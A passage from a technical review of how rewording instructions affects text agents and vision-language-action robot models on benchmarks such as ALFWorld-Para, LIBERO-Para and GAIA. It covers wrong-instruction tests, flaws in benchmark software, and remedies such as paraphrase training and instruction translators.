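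By this measure, 80 to 96% of failures were in planning. The method may count some movement errors as planning failures, because a robot that drops the bowl and then moves about aimlessly also ends up far from the usual path. But such slips are unlikely to explain most of the failures, since the same robots nearly always succeed with the original wording. The exception is a version of π0.5 in which training changed only the part that produces movements. It failed 21% of the time even on the original instructions and had the lowest share of planning failures.

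The choice of paraphrases can change how models rank. Wang and colleagues also ran LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies lighting, camera position and other conditions and includes its own reworded instructions. The six models averaged 84.3% on those instructions but 70.9% on LIBERO-Para. Cosmos Policy came second on one and fifth on the other. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders, but this figure is rough because it is based on only six models.

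Across the same six models, resistance to visual changes was almost uncorrelated with resistance to rewording (rank correlation 0.09). FastWAM succeeded in 71% of episodes under visual and physical changes but in only 51% with paraphrases, so learning to predict a scene did not make it good at following unfamiliar instructions.

### General agents and stronger models

The models tested in ALFWorld-Para have at most 24 billion parameters. The broadest evidence on frontier models comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April and May 2026.

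Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent helps a simulated customer with tasks such as changing a flight. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

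Rewording the instructions barely reduced most frontier models' performance on τ-bench, but it caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. The latest models generally did somewhat better than earlier ones, but not uniformly. Rabanser and colleagues also tested faulty tools and changed data formats. These hardly affected most models, which made the sensitivity to rewording more notable.

They suggest the difference comes from how much freedom the tasks allow. An airline agent has a small set of tools, so it makes much the same calls even if it slightly misreads a request. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead to a different web search, and every later step builds on the wrong results.

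This explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. In τ-bench, the agent can ask the customer what they meant. τ-bench also checks the final state of a database, while GAIA compares the agent's answer with an expected string, so an agent could find the right fact and still be marked wrong for writing it differently. Also, 130 runs (26 tasks with five runs each) are too few to distinguish a five-point loss from chance.

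These paraphrases are less certain to preserve the original meaning than those in ALFWorld-Para. Rabanser and colleagues describe removing formatting errors and very short outputs, but not checking the meaning. In one of their examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The reworded version names France and Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out and could hide a drop in performance caused by the rewording.

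*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gives more exact figures for two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. As the changes to the task description became stronger, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% and GPT-4o's from 95.0% to 88.8%.

These losses of about nine and six points reflect more than rewording, because the stronger changes also add irrelevant information and corrections partway through the task. Each rate also seems to combine runs with and without deliberately injected tool failures, judging by the number of episodes. Ordinary paraphrases alone would probably cause smaller losses for these models.

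The small number of tasks adds uncertainty. Each of Gemini's two rates comes from 160 runs, eight for each task, and the rates differ by only 14 runs, so two tasks could account for the whole difference. Gupta also found that a simple agent, which alternates reasoning and actions, lost 7.5 points, while one that also reflects on its failures lost 10. Each rate comes from 80 runs, so the difference between those losses could easily be chance.

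In these tests, rewording typically lowers the strongest models' scores only slightly when the tools are few and the goal is well defined, but it can lower them noticeably more on open-ended research. Neither study used a large, checked set of object synonyms, the kind of rewording that lowered the smaller agents' scores most. Synonyms lowered scores by 37 points for Mistral Small 3 and 50 points for Qwen3, even though these were the best general-purpose models in ALFWorld-Para.

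### Stable rankings and rigid scoring

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered models' scores but left their rankings fairly stable. If that also held for agents, a leaderboard with fixed wording could still identify the best agent.

ALFWorld-Para supports this only for agents whose scores are far apart. Across all 15 agents, the rank correlation between the original and paraphrased results is about 0.87, mainly because the weakest agents stay at the bottom. Among the seven best agents on the original wording, the correlation is about −0.1, so their original order barely predicts their order on the paraphrases. Mistral Small 3 moves from seventh place to first. The differences in software make this calculation approximate, but it matters because a buyer would be choosing among these agents.

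A stronger objection is that rigid scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity. If a reworded question leads a model to write "twelve" where the scoring rule accepts only "12", its score drops even though the answer is still correct. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the differences between prompts became much smaller when a language model judged the answers by their meaning.

This can't explain most of the losses in ALFWorld and LIBERO, which score the state of the world rather than the agent's choice of words. An agent that leaves the book on the dining table has failed under any reasonable scoring rule. Agents scored by the state of the world more likely lose points because they fail to connect the new wording to the task.

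The objection still applies to GAIA. An evaluator can test it without rerunning the agent by having a person or a language model rescore the saved answers to both versions of each question. If the score gap between the versions shrinks, the original scoring rule caused part of it.

Tests that check the state of the world can still penalise an agent for its format or speed. General-purpose models often write commands that ALFWorld can't parse, so Kim and colleagues allowed up to three more attempts at each step without counting them as extra steps. But they kept the fifty-step limit, so a search that would have succeeded later still counts as a failure.

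## Telling a robust agent from one that ignores the instruction

An agent that never reads its instruction has a paraphrase gap of zero. Suppose a robot sees a table with one bowl and one plate, and every training demonstration of this scene ended with the bowl on the plate. The robot has learned to move the bowl whenever it sees the table, and it succeeds in 95% of episodes. It will still succeed in 95% after any rewording, because the words never affected what it did. A robot that reads and understands every version of the instruction would get the same two scores.

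To tell the two robots apart, an evaluator has to ask for a different task. If the instruction becomes "push the plate to the edge of the table", the robot that reads instructions will push the plate, while the robot that ignores them will still put the bowl on it.

### Opposite conclusions from the same robot tasks

Researchers who reworded LIBERO's instructions disagreed about whether the robots were robust to the new wording or ignored the instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one of the benchmark's conditions at a time. A language model rewrote the instructions by adding irrelevant chat, describing objects indirectly or changing how much reasoning the sentence required. Rewording lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, while moving the camera lowered it by about 62. With reworded instructions, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT,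 a later version of OpenVLA with an additional wrist camera, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%.

Fei and colleagues suspected that rewording the instruction lowered success only slightly because the models were ignoring it, so they deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO-Object, a group of tasks in which the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. They also changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, in both the instruction and the success check. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original item. They concluded that the models largely ignore language. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) published *LIBERO-Plus* at a conference, they left this claim out of the abstract.

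*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied objects, positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings. It reports severe sensitivity to even minimal paraphrasing, but also a robot that did the same thing when the instruction was "xxx". Two later studies using LIBERO-Para found drops of 15 to 52 points from paraphrases alone.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the researchers describe their numbers. A 25-point loss is small only compared with the loss from moving a camera. The original OpenVLA lost 49.7 points in the same test, so it could not have been ignoring language. *LIBERO-PRO*'s scores do not collapse when instructions are reworded. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reprints its leaderboard, where six earlier models succeed in 74 to 98% of episodes with reworded instructions. The scores near zero occur when objects move or the task changes.

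Some of the leaderboard scores may not measure the effect of rewording. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the benchmark's loader takes the instruction from the task file's name, which stays the same when someone rewrites the text inside. A test program that passes on this string therefore gives the robot the original wording. They could not establish which entries this affects. In an independent rerun that used the rewritten text, π0.5 still scored 96%, so its result seems sound. OpenVLA's 98% on the reworded LIBERO-Goal tasks is more doubtful, because Li and colleagues measured 76% for it with the original wording.

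A separate problem is that LIBERO-Plus adds settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to the instruction in 85% of its task variants, according to *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026). Removing them raised the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA, a small model, by 18 to 52 points, depending on the task group. The success rates of eight other models changed by at most 8 points. A camera change can therefore look more harmful than it is, because the robot also has to cope with the stray text. Saving the exact string that the model receives in every episode would expose both problems.

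### The wrong-instruction test

Li and colleagues measured directly how much of a robot's success needs the instruction:

1. Run the robot on a task with the correct instruction, and call its success rate *C*.
2. Restart it from the same initial states, but use the instruction of another task from the same group. Li's team used the one five places further on.
3. Keep the scene and the success check unchanged. The robot now succeeds only if it completes the original task, which nobody has requested.
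4. Call this success rate *W*, and calculate the share of success that needs the instruction:

language share = (*C* − *W*) / *C*

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.8% of episodes on LIBERO-Spatial with the correct instruction and in 74.4% with the wrong one. Its language share, the fraction of its successes that depended on the correct instruction, is (96.8 − 74.4) / 96.8, or 23%. The agent could achieve the other 77% using the scene alone.

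The wrong instruction is a better test than a blank one because it appeared in the robot's training. A robot that fails with a blank instruction may need the instruction's content, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted its behavior. The target replacement in LIBERO-Plus is also harder to interpret because it changes the success check. A robot can fail that test by ignoring the new instruction or by trying to follow it and missing the tomato sauce.

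The language share is an upper limit because a wrong instruction can lead a robot away from a task that it would have completed from the scene alone. The instruction swap also predates Li's study. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) uses the same swap and credits it to an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-CF.

### Three robot models on four groups of tasks

Li and colleagues ran the test on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and measured the paraphrase gap on the same tasks. LIBERO-Long contains longer tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. A negative gap means the robot did better with paraphrases.

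| Robot model | Tasks | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction | Language share | Paraphrase gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8% | 74.4% | 23% | 1.0 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0% | 96.4% | 2% | 1.6 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 10.4 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 95.0% | 87.0% | 8% | 3.0 points |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8% | 72.4% | 27% | 1.2 points |
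| π0.5 | Object | 98.0% | 32.0% | 67% | −1.0 points |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2% | 0.0% | 100% | 7.2 points |
| π0.5 | Long | 95.0% | 58.0% | 39% | 4.0 points |
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6% | 2.4% | 97% | 38.0 points |
| OpenVLA | Object | 87.6% | 1.2% | 99% | 15.6 points |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 36.8 points |
| OpenVLA | Long | 55.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 19.0 points |

Paraphrases clearly lowered success only where the language share was near 100%. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the drop was distinguishable from zero only on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same scene. On LIBERO-Object, each target comes with its own set of other groceries, so a robot can recognise the task from the items on the table. When the instruction named a different item, OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the original one 96% of the time.

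This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a paraphrase can lower success by at most *C* − *W* if it does no more harm than another task's instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, that limit is 1.6 points, so its gap there had to be small. Dividing the paraphrase gap by *C* − *W* is more informative, because it shows what share of the success that depended on the instruction is lost after rewording. On LIBERO-Goal, that share was 10% for OpenVLA-OFT, 7% for π0.5 and 48% for OpenVLA. The two stronger models do use the instruction there, and they still follow most rewordings.

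An agent can also rely heavily on the instruction and still handle paraphrases well. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 needed the instruction for 67% of its success but did no worse when the instruction was paraphrased.

The shares for two of the groups need careful interpretation. On LIBERO-Long, the robot could not carry out any of the wrong instructions, because each task has its own scene and the requested objects were missing. The result there shows whether a robot goes ahead with the usual task when it cannot do what the instruction asks. On LIBERO-Spatial, Li's team checked that the objects in the wrong instruction's goal existed, but there may not have been a bowl where the instruction said. If a robot looks for "the bowl on the stove", finds none and takes the usual bowl, it has used the instruction, but the test counts it as ignoring the instruction.

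### How far this settles the disagreement

Both conclusions hold for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, but for different tasks. The blank instruction made no difference on LIBERO-Object, and the "xxx" in *LIBERO-PRO* replaced a request to put salad dressing in a basket, also a LIBERO-Object task. LIBERO-Para uses only LIBERO-Goal, where the robot needs the instruction. Averaging over all four groups hides this difference. OpenVLA-OFT's mean paraphrase gap in the table is 4 points, mostly from LIBERO-Goal.

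Results conflict on whether OpenVLA-OFT needs an instruction for LIBERO-Goal, and the conflict remains unexplained. Fei and colleagues write that removing the instruction caused a significant drop only on the long tasks, which implies that OpenVLA-OFT could manage LIBERO-Goal without one. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four groups succeeded in 100% of LIBERO-Object episodes and 82 to 86% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes when given unreadable instructions. It succeeded in only 10% of LIBERO-Goal episodes, the same rate as a robot that always does the same one of ten tasks.

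The size of the gap on LIBERO-Goal also differs between studies. For OpenVLA-OFT, it was 10.4 points in Li and colleagues' study and about 33 in LIBERO-Para. For π0.5, it was 7.2 and about 26. Li's paraphrases refer to every object by its original name or something close to it, while many of LIBERO-Para's replace the name with a synonym, a change that caused most of the performance drop in that benchmark.

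*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 95.0% of episodes after light rewording such as "Move the wine bottle onto the cabinet top". Its success rate fell to 30.4% when the instruction described the bottle as a sealed container for "grape-based drinks" and the cabinet as "standing storage furniture". An older model, π0, fell from 91.4% to 7.4%. These descriptions are much more obscure than ordinary synonyms, so the results show the direction of the effect better than its usual size.

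Weaker models are also sensitive to wording other than object names. Li and colleagues found that restructuring the sentence lowered OpenVLA's score on LIBERO-Spatial by 48.0 points, while replacing verbs and other minor words lowered it by 14.8. Neither study tested the explanation directly by giving one model both sets of paraphrases in the same software.

### Blank, generic and damaged instructions

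Zhan and colleagues also removed or damaged the instruction in several ways. These are average success rates over the four groups of tasks:

| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Paraphrase | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| Same words in random order | 89.4% | 95.2% |
| Some words masked, lightest level | 72.7% | 92.7% |
| Most words masked, heaviest level | 7.8% | 55.5% |
| Blank | 25.2% | 50.1% |
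| "Do something" | 26.3% | 46.9% |

Without any useful instruction, π0.5 still completed about half of the tasks. This roughly matches its 41% average over the four groups in the wrong-instruction test, although the two teams used differently trained copies of the model. A paraphrase gap near zero on this average is therefore weak evidence that the model understands its instructions.

A robot that still completes its task when the instruction's words are in random order may be picking out key words rather than ignoring the text. "Plate the on bowl put the" still names the bowl and the plate, and few scenes offer more than one likely task with both.

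Masking, which replaces some of an instruction's words with a marker, has another flaw. π0 did worse with heavily masked instructions than with none at all, so the markers themselves seem to have disrupted it. In that case, part of the drop in performance comes from unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

Unfamiliar wording can disrupt even robots that follow instructions well. Ide and colleagues swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal and recorded whether the robot completed the newly requested task or the original one. Every model they tested completed the requested task in 76 to 99% of episodes and the original task in none. Yet adding two neutral words to the correct instruction lowered the two SmolVLA versions' success by 62 and 51 percentage points. The swapped instructions were already familiar from the benchmark, so a robot could obey them by recognising the whole string.

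Recording both outcomes is worth copying. A robot that carries out the wrong instruction and one that moves its arm aimlessly both score zero on the original task, so *W* alone can't distinguish them.

### Failures with the original wording

A robot can read its instruction correctly and still replay a memorised movement. Ide and colleagues found that in six of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the target is in the same place in all fifty test episodes. They moved it by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8% to 22.1%, while π0.5's fell only from 98.2% to 89.5%. Singh and Kanjilal tested π0.5 with larger shifts. It completed every episode with the target in its usual place, about 60% when the target was moved 14 centimetres, and about 10% or less when it was moved 28 centimetres.

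Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing entirely, and the robot reached for the spot where it normally stood.

Changing the task is a harder test to run correctly. On *LIBERO-PRO*'s leaderboard, the six earlier models complete at most 10% of the changed tasks in any group. But if the software takes the instruction from the file name, the robot receives the old instruction while the success check tests for the new goal, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would score zero. In the independent rerun that Singh and Kanjilal cite, giving π0.5 the new instruction raised its score from 4% to 26%, which is still poor. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* reports a similar score for π0.5 on a different set of recombined tasks, where it was the best model at 21.2%.

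### Reading the two results together

An evaluator can run the wrong-instruction test on text agents too. In ALFWorld, the evaluator chooses a room that allows at least two tasks, gives the agent the instruction for one and checks whether it completes the other. The test adds one run per task to an evaluation that already compares original and reworded instructions.

| | Success lost with the wrong instruction | Success kept with the wrong instruction |
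|---|---|---|
| **Small paraphrase gap** | The agent uses the instruction and copes with the kinds of rewording in the test. Example: π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, with object names kept. | The agent can do the task without the instruction. The small gap supports no claim about understanding language. Example: OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object. |
| **Large paraphrase gap** | The agent uses the instruction but depends on its wording. The original score does not predict success with other phrasings. Example: OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal. | The agent does not need the content, but something about the new text disrupts it, or the test is faulty. None of Li's twelve results falls here. |

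A result in the top-left cell justifies calling an agent robust only to the kinds of paraphrase tested. For example, π0.5 belongs in that cell when tested with Li's paraphrases, but in the cell below when tested with LIBERO-Para's synonyms. Robustness to moved objects needs a separate test.

If a result falls in the top-right cell, the evaluator should move the test to scenes that allow several tasks. Adding paraphrases won't help, since the agent can succeed without reading any of them. The score may still be useful to someone whose robot will face only one task per scene.

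For the bottom-right cell, the evaluator should first check the strings the agent received and rerun the original wording to measure the noise. If the gap remains, adding a few neutral words to the original instruction will show whether unfamiliar text alone disrupts the agent.

Many results will fall between the cells, as π0.5 does on LIBERO-Long with a language share of 39%. Dividing the paraphrase gap by *C* − *W* helps in these cases. If an agent succeeds in 90% of episodes with the correct instruction and 60% with the wrong one, a paraphrase gap of 15 points means that rewording removed half of the success that depended on reading the instruction. Noise dominates the ratio when *C* − *W* is very small, and Li and colleagues left the ratio out wherever *C* − *W* was below 10 points.

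## Reducing wording dependence without spoiling the test

Developers have tried to make agents less dependent on wording by changing how they choose actions, how they are trained, the text they receive, or the design of their networks. The first approach needs no retraining. Sampling several answers from a language model and keeping the most common one often raises accuracy. Li and colleagues tested *paraphrase consensus*, a version of this method for robots.

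### Asking with several wordings at once

At each step, the program gives the robot model the current camera image with four wordings of the instruction and gets four proposed movements. It carries out the movement closest to the other three. It doesn't average the four, because averaging a grasp from the left with a grasp from the right would cause a collision.

These are the results for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, with 250 episodes per row:

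| What the program does | Success | Difference from the original instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the original instruction | 85.6% | |
| Uses one paraphrase | 47.6% | −38.0 points |
| Takes the consensus of the original and three paraphrases | 68.8% | −16.8 points |
| Takes the consensus of three paraphrases | 53.2% | −32.4 points |
| Picks the paraphrase with the most confident movement | 57.6% | −28.0 points |
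| Takes the consensus of four random samples with one paraphrase | 58.0% | −27.6 points |

The 68.8% isn't achievable in practice, because a user won't type the training instruction. Without that instruction, consensus scored 5.6 points higher than a single paraphrase, a difference that could be due to chance.

To see why, let *a*\* be a correct movement and write the movement that the model proposes with wording *k* as *a*\* + *b*ₖ + εₖ. The bias *b*ₖ is the error that this wording causes every time, and εₖ is random noise that averages zero. If the noise is independent with variance σ², the average of *K* proposals has

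expected squared error = |average of the *b*ₖ|² + σ²/*K*

More queries shrink the noise term. They shrink the bias term only if the biases point in different directions and cancel.

Suppose three paraphrases make the gripper stop 4, 5 and 6 centimetres too far to the right, with random noise of 2 centimetres. One paraphrase chosen at random has an expected squared error of (16 + 25 + 36)/3 + 4 = 29.7, or a typical error of 5.4 centimetres. Averaging the stopping positions from all three reduces the expected squared error to 25 + 4/3 = 26.3, or a typical error of 5.1 centimetres. Averaging over a thousand such paraphrases would still leave the gripper 5 centimetres off.

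The formula describes an average, whereas Li and colleagues pick one proposal from the same biased set. They also separated noise from bias. Taking the consensus of four random samples with a single paraphrase removes noise but not that paraphrase's bias. This beat a single sample by 6.4 points but stayed 27.6 points below the original instruction. With four samples of the original instruction, the robot succeeded in 86.4% of episodes, so taking a consensus does no harm in itself.

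Language models fare better because they have learned from many phrasings, so no single wording has a special status. OpenVLA had trained on only one string per task, and it didn't reliably recognise even that one. When the original instruction was among the four phrasings, the model was most confident with it at only 37% of steps, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The method is also slow. For OpenVLA-OFT, four queries took about three times as long as one (301 versus 101 milliseconds), even though the program processed the images only once.

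Disagreement between the proposals may still be a useful warning of failure. In a version of LIBERO-Spatial with an extra mug in the scene, it predicted OpenVLA-OFT's failures slightly better than chance from the first step, before the other signals Li and colleagues tested became informative.

### Training on paraphrases

Li and colleagues then trained OpenVLA further on its own LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations. They kept the recorded movements but replaced the ten instructions with 210 paraphrases. The training took about an hour and used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. They trained a control model on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps, but with the original instructions.

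| Model | Original instruction | Paraphrases used in training | Held-out conversational paraphrases | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | Not tested |

After training on paraphrases, the model scored 2.0 points higher with a paraphrase than with the original instruction. The control still scored 32.0 points lower with a paraphrase, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. A second training run gave nearly the same result. Both models did slightly worse than before on the original instruction, but those drops could be due to chance.

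After training, the model failed the wrong-instruction test as often as before, which suggests that it did not close the gap by ignoring its instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, the same training cut the loss from 36.8 to 4.0 points, while the control lost 43.6 points.

Adding a penalty for acting differently on two wordings brought no measurable further gain. The penalty was similar in aim to the contrastive loss of Aissi and colleagues.

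A robot trained this way might stop noticing small but real differences between tasks. The wrong-instruction test can't detect this, because it swaps whole tasks. The human reader on Li's team judged that about a third of the paraphrases changed the task, and the same generator and filter produced the training set. If "drop the bowl" and "place the bowl" both come with a recording of careful placement, the robot learns to treat them alike.

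The results hint at this. The control lost 40.2 points on paraphrases the reader had rejected and 25.9 on the others. The model trained on paraphrases lost 1.9 points on the rejected ones and gained 4.9 on the rest, so it reacted less to the difference between the two groups. Li and colleagues say that one reader's judgements aren't enough to establish whether the model has become too insensitive.

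Their paraphrases also keep the objects' names or something close to them. Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026), in *CoBoVLA*, tried a harder case with SmolVLA, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on LIBERO-Goal demonstrations with instructions drawn from a pool of 27,222 paraphrases, then tested it on 200 episodes from LIBERO-Para, which includes object synonyms. Success on LIBERO-Para rose from 8% to only 36.5%, and success with the original instructions fell from 83% to 67%. They had no control with equal training on the original instructions, so the paraphrases may not have caused that 16-point fall.

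### Translating the user's words

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and rewrite the instruction before the agent reads it. The simplest way is to replace the user's sentence with the most similar training instruction. Li and colleagues tried this on 1,398 LIBERO paraphrases, measuring similarity by comparing three-letter sequences, and the program chose the right instruction 95.5% of the time. Its accuracy was only 75.7% for restructured sentences in LIBERO-Spatial, where the tasks differ only in which bowl the robot should take. A wrong choice makes the robot do a different task, and the method works only if every possible request corresponds to a training instruction.

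Kim and colleagues wrote BINDIntent, a translator for ALFWorld agents that replaces only object names. Deciding when to replace a name is difficult. Changing "novel" to "book" immediately may be too early, since an unopened drawer might hold something labelled "novel", but the agent may run out of steps if the translator waits until it has opened everything.

BINDIntent works as follows:

1. Find the object expressions in the instruction, such as "novel" and "end table".
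2. Compare each expression with every label the agent has seen so far, using the distance between word embeddings.
3. Accept only exact matches at the start of the episode, and allow a larger distance with each step.
4. Estimate *p*, the probability that an unseen object would be a worse match than the best one so far. The program does this by fitting a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, to the distances of the acceptable labels.
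5. Calculate *p*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of places the agent hasn't explored. This is the probability that the best match will stay the best.
6. Decide at random whether to commit, so that the total probability of having committed equals the highest value of *p*ᵏ so far.
7. After committing, replace the expression with the best-matching label before the agent reads the instruction.

If *p* is 0.9 and ten places are unexplored, the program will have committed with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. When only two are left, that probability is 0.81. If the program hasn't committed when the value is 0.35 and the value then jumps directly to 0.81, it commits at that step with probability (0.81 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) = 0.71.

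Kim and colleagues compared BINDIntent with two simpler translators. One commits to the closest label immediately, and the other asks the agent's own language model at each step whether to choose a label or wait. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld-Para for the 7-billion-parameter GiGPO agent and, in the last column, for Mistral Small 3:

| Translator | GiGPO, object names unchanged | GiGPO, object synonyms | GiGPO, all paraphrases | Mistral, all paraphrases |
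|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 12.1% | 61.8% | 63.8% |
| Closest label immediately | 62.5% | 41.9% | 54.1% | 34.9% |
| Agent's own model | 86.7% | 23.9% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| BINDIntent | 88.9% | 57.6% | 77.4% | 66.8% |

Committing immediately helps with synonyms but ruins many episodes in which the instruction already used the right name. BINDIntent avoids most of that damage and adds only about 0.4 milliseconds per step, because it doesn't call a language model.

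Even with BINDIntent, the GiGPO agent's success rate is 31 points lower with synonyms than with the original names. The three models with at least 14 billion parameters scored 3 to 4 points lower with it when the object names were unchanged, so the program sometimes replaces a word these models would have understood. In ScienceWorld, it raised average scores by only 2.1 to 3.4 points. It doesn't address questions and hints, and it can't help an agent that never finds the object.

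An evaluator should count a translator as part of the agent, like a developer's prompt, and report results with and without it.

### Separating language from action

In many robot models, one network processes the words and the camera image together. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that this causes the failures on paraphrases, and that the models still represent the right task internally. They compared the movement that VLA-Adapter proposed for a paraphrase with the movements it proposed for all ten original instructions in the same scene. The closest match belonged to the right task in 67.5% of cases, compared with 10% expected by chance. For π0.5, the rate was 94.1%.

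Yin and Zhang also copied one set of internal features from a run with the original instruction into a run with the paraphrase, which raised success from 60% to 96%. They consider this causal proof that the task information survives rewording. But the copied features already contain the task information from the original instruction, so the result shows only that the rest of the network works when it gets familiar input.

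Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They used eight tasks to estimate how paraphrasing shifts the features, then removed that shift on two other tasks. The success rate rose from 55% to 90%, though over only 20 episodes.

The proposed remedy, Grounded Semantic Re-Binding (GSR), adds a frozen language model, T5, that reads the instruction without seeing the image. In VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA, GSR replaces the instruction in the original language input with the fixed sentence "perform the task", so the robot has to rely on T5. It then trains a new action component from scratch, using only the original instructions. Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter without replacing the original input barely helped (47.3%, up from 46.8%).

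CoBoVLA separates the two parts more strictly. A small text model translates the instruction into six codes, each from a list of 32. A planner uses the codes and the camera images to choose a series of motion segments. A third component turns these into motor commands. Only the text model receives the words, so two sentences with the same codes produce the same behaviour. Arora and colleagues trained the text model on their 27,222 paraphrases.

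| Model | Trained on paraphrases | LIBERO-Goal, original wording | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | No | 72.0% | 4.5% |
| SmolVLA with GSR | No | 78.0% | 49.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | No | 98.2% | 46.8% |
| VLA-Adapter with GSR | No | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| π0.5 | No | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 with GSR | No | 91.0% | 75.6% |
| CoBoVLA | Yes | 91.4% | 81.1% |

GSR helped the weaker models most. With GSR, π0.5, which had been trained on much more varied data, gained two points on paraphrases and lost two on the original wording. Doubling the training time restored its score on the original wording.

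Yin and Zhang also built ParaVLA, a small model that keeps language and vision apart until the final action component. It succeeded in 92% of episodes with the original instructions and 91% with one simple paraphrase per task, such as "switch the stove on". It scored only 72.5% on LIBERO-Para, though they describe its robustness as near-perfect. Using a larger vision model didn't bring the improvement they expected.

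CoBoVLA's codes make its mistakes easier to trace because an evaluator can see wrong codes before the robot moves. The text model produced the right codes for 84.5% of LIBERO-Para sentences. The robot succeeded 91.0% of the time with the right codes, about as often as with the original wording, and 27.2% of the time with wrong ones. In one task, the paraphrases replaced "cabinet" with "sideboard", and the text model turned 32 of the 34 paraphrases into the codes for putting the bowl on a plate.

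These LIBERO-Para results involve only ten tasks, so a robot can do well by sorting each sentence into one of ten groups. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a program could match each paraphrase to the closest original instruction and pass that instruction to an existing robot model, but they didn't test this approach. They also cite a tiny robot policy that replaces language with a table of forty task numbers and still succeeds in 95.8% of LIBERO episodes.

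CoBoVLA's results on two-step requests are harder to explain by sorting alone. CoBoVLA completed both steps in 48.8% of 160 episodes, although no demonstration combined two tasks and its text model had never trained on those task pairs.

### When paraphrases become the new fixed text

A public set of paraphrases can become training data just as the original instructions did, even if nobody copies the test. When Arora and colleagues had a language model write their training paraphrases, 74 were identical to sentences in LIBERO-Para. They removed these, but a filter for exact matches misses a sentence that differs by one word.

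In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such near-copies on question benchmarks. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, and found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the copies they found for another programming benchmark, and filters did even worse on MBPP.

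They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model hadn't seen. It didn't rise on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored near chance there. When they included reworded items at the low rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

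The training items came with worked solutions, so the experiment tests more than familiarity with phrasing. It still shows that keeping test items private isn't enough when the training data contain items of the same type. An agent trained on a thousand polite requests written by one language model may do well on the next hundred because it has learned that model's style.

Evaluators can therefore withhold whole kinds of paraphrase as well as individual sentences:

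| Phrasings in the test | Who knows them beforehand | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Public sentences | Everyone | The agent can handle wordings it may have practised |
| New sentences of a public kind | Only the evaluator | Practice carries over to similar sentences |
| A withheld kind, such as object synonyms or requests written by people | Only the evaluator | Practice carries over to other ways of speaking |

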